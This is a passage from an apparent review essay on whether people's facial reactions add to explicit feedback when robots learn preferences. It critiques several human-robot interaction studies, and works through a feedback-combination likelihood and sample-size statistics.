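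The researchers recruited 360 people online and kept 194, excluding those who withdrew, had a poor connection or provided too little usable video. Webcams filmed the participants, who were not told to be expressive. At the end, 116 preferred the late helper, 50 preferred the early one and 28 had no preference. The researchers trained classifiers to predict these answers.

The explicit feedback was a survey after each game that asked whether people had liked the program's behavior and how helpful, competent and annoying they found it. This is close to asking for the preference itself, so facial reactions have less to add to the survey than they would to a few button presses. The nonverbal data consisted of 59 numbers per game. Of these, 51 were the average, maximum and variability of 17 facial action units, and the other eight described how much the gaze and head moved.

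Each classifier trained on 193 people and predicted the preference of the one left out. The scores are F1 averaged over the three possible answers, which gives the small group with no preference as much weight as each of the other two. Always predicting the late helper scores 0.25, and guessing each answer at random as often as people gave it scores 0.33.

| Classifier | Survey | Survey and nonverbal data | Change | Best score with game or personal data as well |
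|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.03 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 | 0.54 |

Three of the four classifiers improved. Candon and colleagues suspect that the fourth did worse because nearest-neighbor methods handle outliers badly and people's reactions vary widely. The comparison directly measures what reactions add to explicit feedback, so it is some of the best evidence available, but the size of the gain is doubtful.

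The scores in the table are the best from several ways of preparing the data. The researchers prepared the survey answers in four ways and the nonverbal data in 20 (four ways of combining them, each with five levels of compression). If they tried every combination, the survey score is the best of four and the combined score is the best of 80. Even if the nonverbal data were useless and the scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 80 independent scores would beat the best of four by about 0.03 on average. The effect was probably smaller here because the versions shared much of their data. The researchers also tuned the classifiers' settings on the survey data alone, which favors the survey score.

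The last column doesn't show what facial reactions add once the agent also has data on what happened in the game. All the models with game data also had nonverbal data, so the extra improvement could come from the game data alone. A model with survey and game data but no facial reactions would have settled this.

In a random forest that used all the data, the three most important features were survey answers about how much people liked the behavior, how annoying they found the program and how competent it seemed. The next two were facial features: blinking in the game with the late helper, and raised outer eyebrows, lowered lip corners and stretched lips in the game with the early helper. People were playing as well as judging, so some of these movements may reflect concentration or their own mistakes. Each person also provided only one label, a choice between two whole games, which is much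 less than an agent needs to learn which of its actions were good.

### Adding faces to a robot's path

Unlike the Space Invaders study, the virtual warehouse study compares faces with task information. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict 60 people's ratings of a robot guide from their faces alone, the navigation data alone, or both. The navigation data covered the positions of the robot, the person and nearby pedestrians, as well as the destination and the obstacles.

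One hundred human judges did the same task. They saw an animated face, a moving map or both, and earned a bonus for each rating they guessed correctly. The map included the direction of the person's gaze, so the animated face added mainly eye and lip movements. The table shows F1 scores for predicting the exact rating from 1 to 5. Random guessing scored between 0.17 and 0.21.

| Rating | Predictor | Face | Navigation | Both |
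|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Human judges | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Competence | Random forest | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Surprise | Human judges | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Surprise | Random forest | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Clear intentions | Human judges | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Clear intentions | Random forest | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The random forest could learn something about surprise from faces alone, but adding faces to the navigation data made its predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested three kinds of neural network. In the 12 comparisons across four models and three ratings, adding faces raised the score five times, lowered it six times and left it unchanged once. Adding faces significantly reduced the human judges' error only for clear intentions, from 1.19 to 1.07 points on the five-point scale.

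The face probably added so little because the robot's mistakes were obvious from its movement. When a robot spins on the spot for 20 seconds, that movement is enough to predict that people will think it looks confused. The headset tracked the eyes and lips, so it may also have missed lowered brows, which were among the more informative signs in other studies.

These tests used new moments from people whose other ratings were in the training data. When the researchers tested on new people, they narrowed the robot's field of view whenever they used navigation data by itself, so comparing those scores with the ones for the combined data doesn't isolate what the face contributes. They recommend that designers with limited computing power prioritize reliable tracking of people's positions over detailed facial expressions. That is sensible for a robot guide, but a robot's path is less informative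 when success depends on a person's taste.

### Rating a robot photographer

Taste matters more in portrait photography. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), a small robot called Shutter took six photographs of each of 40 people. Before each photo, it performed four actions, such as centering the person's face, turning away, telling a joke or asking for a smile.

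The participants then watched recordings of themselves with the robot and rated every action from 1 to 7 for photographic skill, social appropriateness and entertainment. With 24 actions per person, this gave 960 actions with three ratings each. This method provides labels even for moments when nobody would have pressed a button. The Mario study lacked such labels.

A recurrent network learned to predict the ratings from the face, gaze and head movements, and the type of action the robot had just performed. On new people, its average error for photographic skill was 1.16 points, significantly lower than the error from always predicting the average rating. For social appropriateness and entertainment, its error was not significantly lower than this baseline's.

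The result for skill doesn't show that facial reactions helped, because the robot's action could account for some or all of the improvement. Suppose everyone gives the robot a 6 for centering their face and a 2 for turning away, and the two actions are equally common. Always predicting the average of 4 would be off by 2 points every time, while a model given only the action would make no errors. Zhang and colleagues did not test a model with the action but no reactions.

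Their practical findings would help anyone running the four-group experiment. Participants who rated all three qualities of one action before moving on needed about 35% less time than those who went through the whole recording once for each quality. Participants also found the interaction easier to remember when they rated it after every photo rather than every third, though the more frequent interruptions may have been more disruptive (p = 0.053).

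### Presses and faces in the same recording

*REACT* contains full recordings of the sessions with the photographer. They show the same 40 people, so they don't count as a second sample. In its other dataset, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and pressed keys to teach it to be a better teammate. That dataset has about 12 minutes per person, with the keypresses, the player's face and the game state recorded together.

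This data is enough to measure how much seeing the face improves prediction. A researcher could train one model to predict a person's next keypress from the game and their earlier presses, train another that also receives the face, and compare the two on people whose data neither model was trained on. The paper that introduced the data examined whether people remain expressive, measured by the sum of all their facial action units, but did not make this comparison.

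The Nao crossed to the person's side three times in the third and fourth games, but only once, at the end, in the fifth and sixth. People's faces moved significantly more across all the visits in the third and fourth games than during the later ones. But the robot had finished its own side before the later visits, so time alone may not explain the drop. Facial movement also declined significantly between the first visit in the third game and the last visit in the fourth, which is a cleaner comparison.

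With the photographer, expressiveness fell slightly over the 24 actions, though it tended to rise during the four actions before each photo. The correlations were weak. Expressiveness was measured as the sum of the facial action units, which can't distinguish delight from annoyance, so it shows how much people's faces moved but not how informative those movements were.

The value that reactions add to explicit feedback may change over time. A short experiment will overstate what reactions would contribute over months if faces become less expressive before people tire of pressing keys to give feedback, and understate it if people stop pressing keys first.

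### Combining presses with other signals

An agent that receives several kinds of feedback needs a rule for combining them. In the 2026 pizza study, Candon and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as evidence that some actions are better than others. The robot looks for the preferences $w$ that maximize

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \prod_{\text{feedback}} \frac{\sum_{a \in f^+} e^{\beta R_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{a \in f^+ \cup\, f^-} e^{\beta R_w(s,a)}}$$

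where $f^+$ contains the accepted actions, $f^-$ the rejected ones, and $R_w(s,a)$ is the reward for an action under those preferences. If the person presses the button for "good", the robot's action goes into $f^+$ and everything else it could have done goes into $f^-$. A press for "bad" does the reverse. When the person acts, their own action goes into $f^+$ and their alternatives into $f^-$.

Under this rule, praise carries more information than criticism when there are many options. Suppose the robot had four possible actions. A person who valued all four equally would press "good" with probability 1/4 and "bad" with probability 3/4. A person whose preferences made the press certain would give it with probability 1. Praise can therefore raise the odds of such preferences over equal ones by a factor of 4, and criticism by only 1.33. The person's own choices can be as informative as praise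 and require no extra effort.

The rule has one $\beta$ for explicit feedback and another for implicit feedback, and evidence with a lower $\beta$ counts for less. In principle, a smile or frown could be another factor in the product, with a low $\beta$ because it is less reliable. Candon and colleagues did not include faces, so their gain from combining choices and presses doesn't show what faces would add.

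The brain-signal experiment in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* also doesn't measure what brain signals add to explicit feedback, because none of its three training conditions uses deliberate human feedback such as button presses.

### What small samples can show

Small gains are hard to measure, and many of these studies involve few people. The most common mistake is to count runs or video clips as if they were people. If $n$ people each complete $k$ runs, the variance of the average result is

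$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nk}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is how much people differ from each other and $\sigma_r$ is how much one person's runs differ. Suppose $\sigma_p$ is 20 points and $\sigma_r$ is 10 points.

| People | Runs per person | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10.0 |

Another 95 runs with the same person barely help, because they provide no information about anyone else. The first row matches the design used for face valuing's main results.

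The same applies to clips of a face. If a predictor's errors on two clips of the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ clips from each of $n$ people provide as much information about its accuracy on people in general as this number of independent clips:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1 between clips, 5,000 clips of one face are worth about 10 independent ones, and adding more clips of that face would not raise the number above 10. The Mario study had roughly 400 clips from each of 498 people. At the same correlation, its roughly 200,000 clips would be worth about 4,900 independent ones, still more than enough to show that the predictor beats guessing.

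In EMPATHIC's live test, the taxi earned a positive return with nine of ten people. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%, so the method could fail for almost half of its users or hardly ever fail.

Even the Space Invaders study, with 194 people, is too small to measure a small gain reliably. A gain of three percentage points in plain accuracy would amount to about six people. Suppose one model uses faces and another doesn't, and exactly one of them is right in a fifth of cases. If the model with faces is three points more accurate, a study would need about 1,700 people for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it is six points more accurate, the study would need about 430.

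The live experiment has similar requirements. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that the number of people in each should be 16 divided by the square of the expected difference, measured in standard deviations. Each group would need 64 people if using the video improved the return by half a standard deviation, and 400 if the improvement were a fifth of one. Fewer people would be needed if everyone tried both agents, but reactions may fade during a session, so half of the people should start with the agent that uses the video and half with the one that ignores it.
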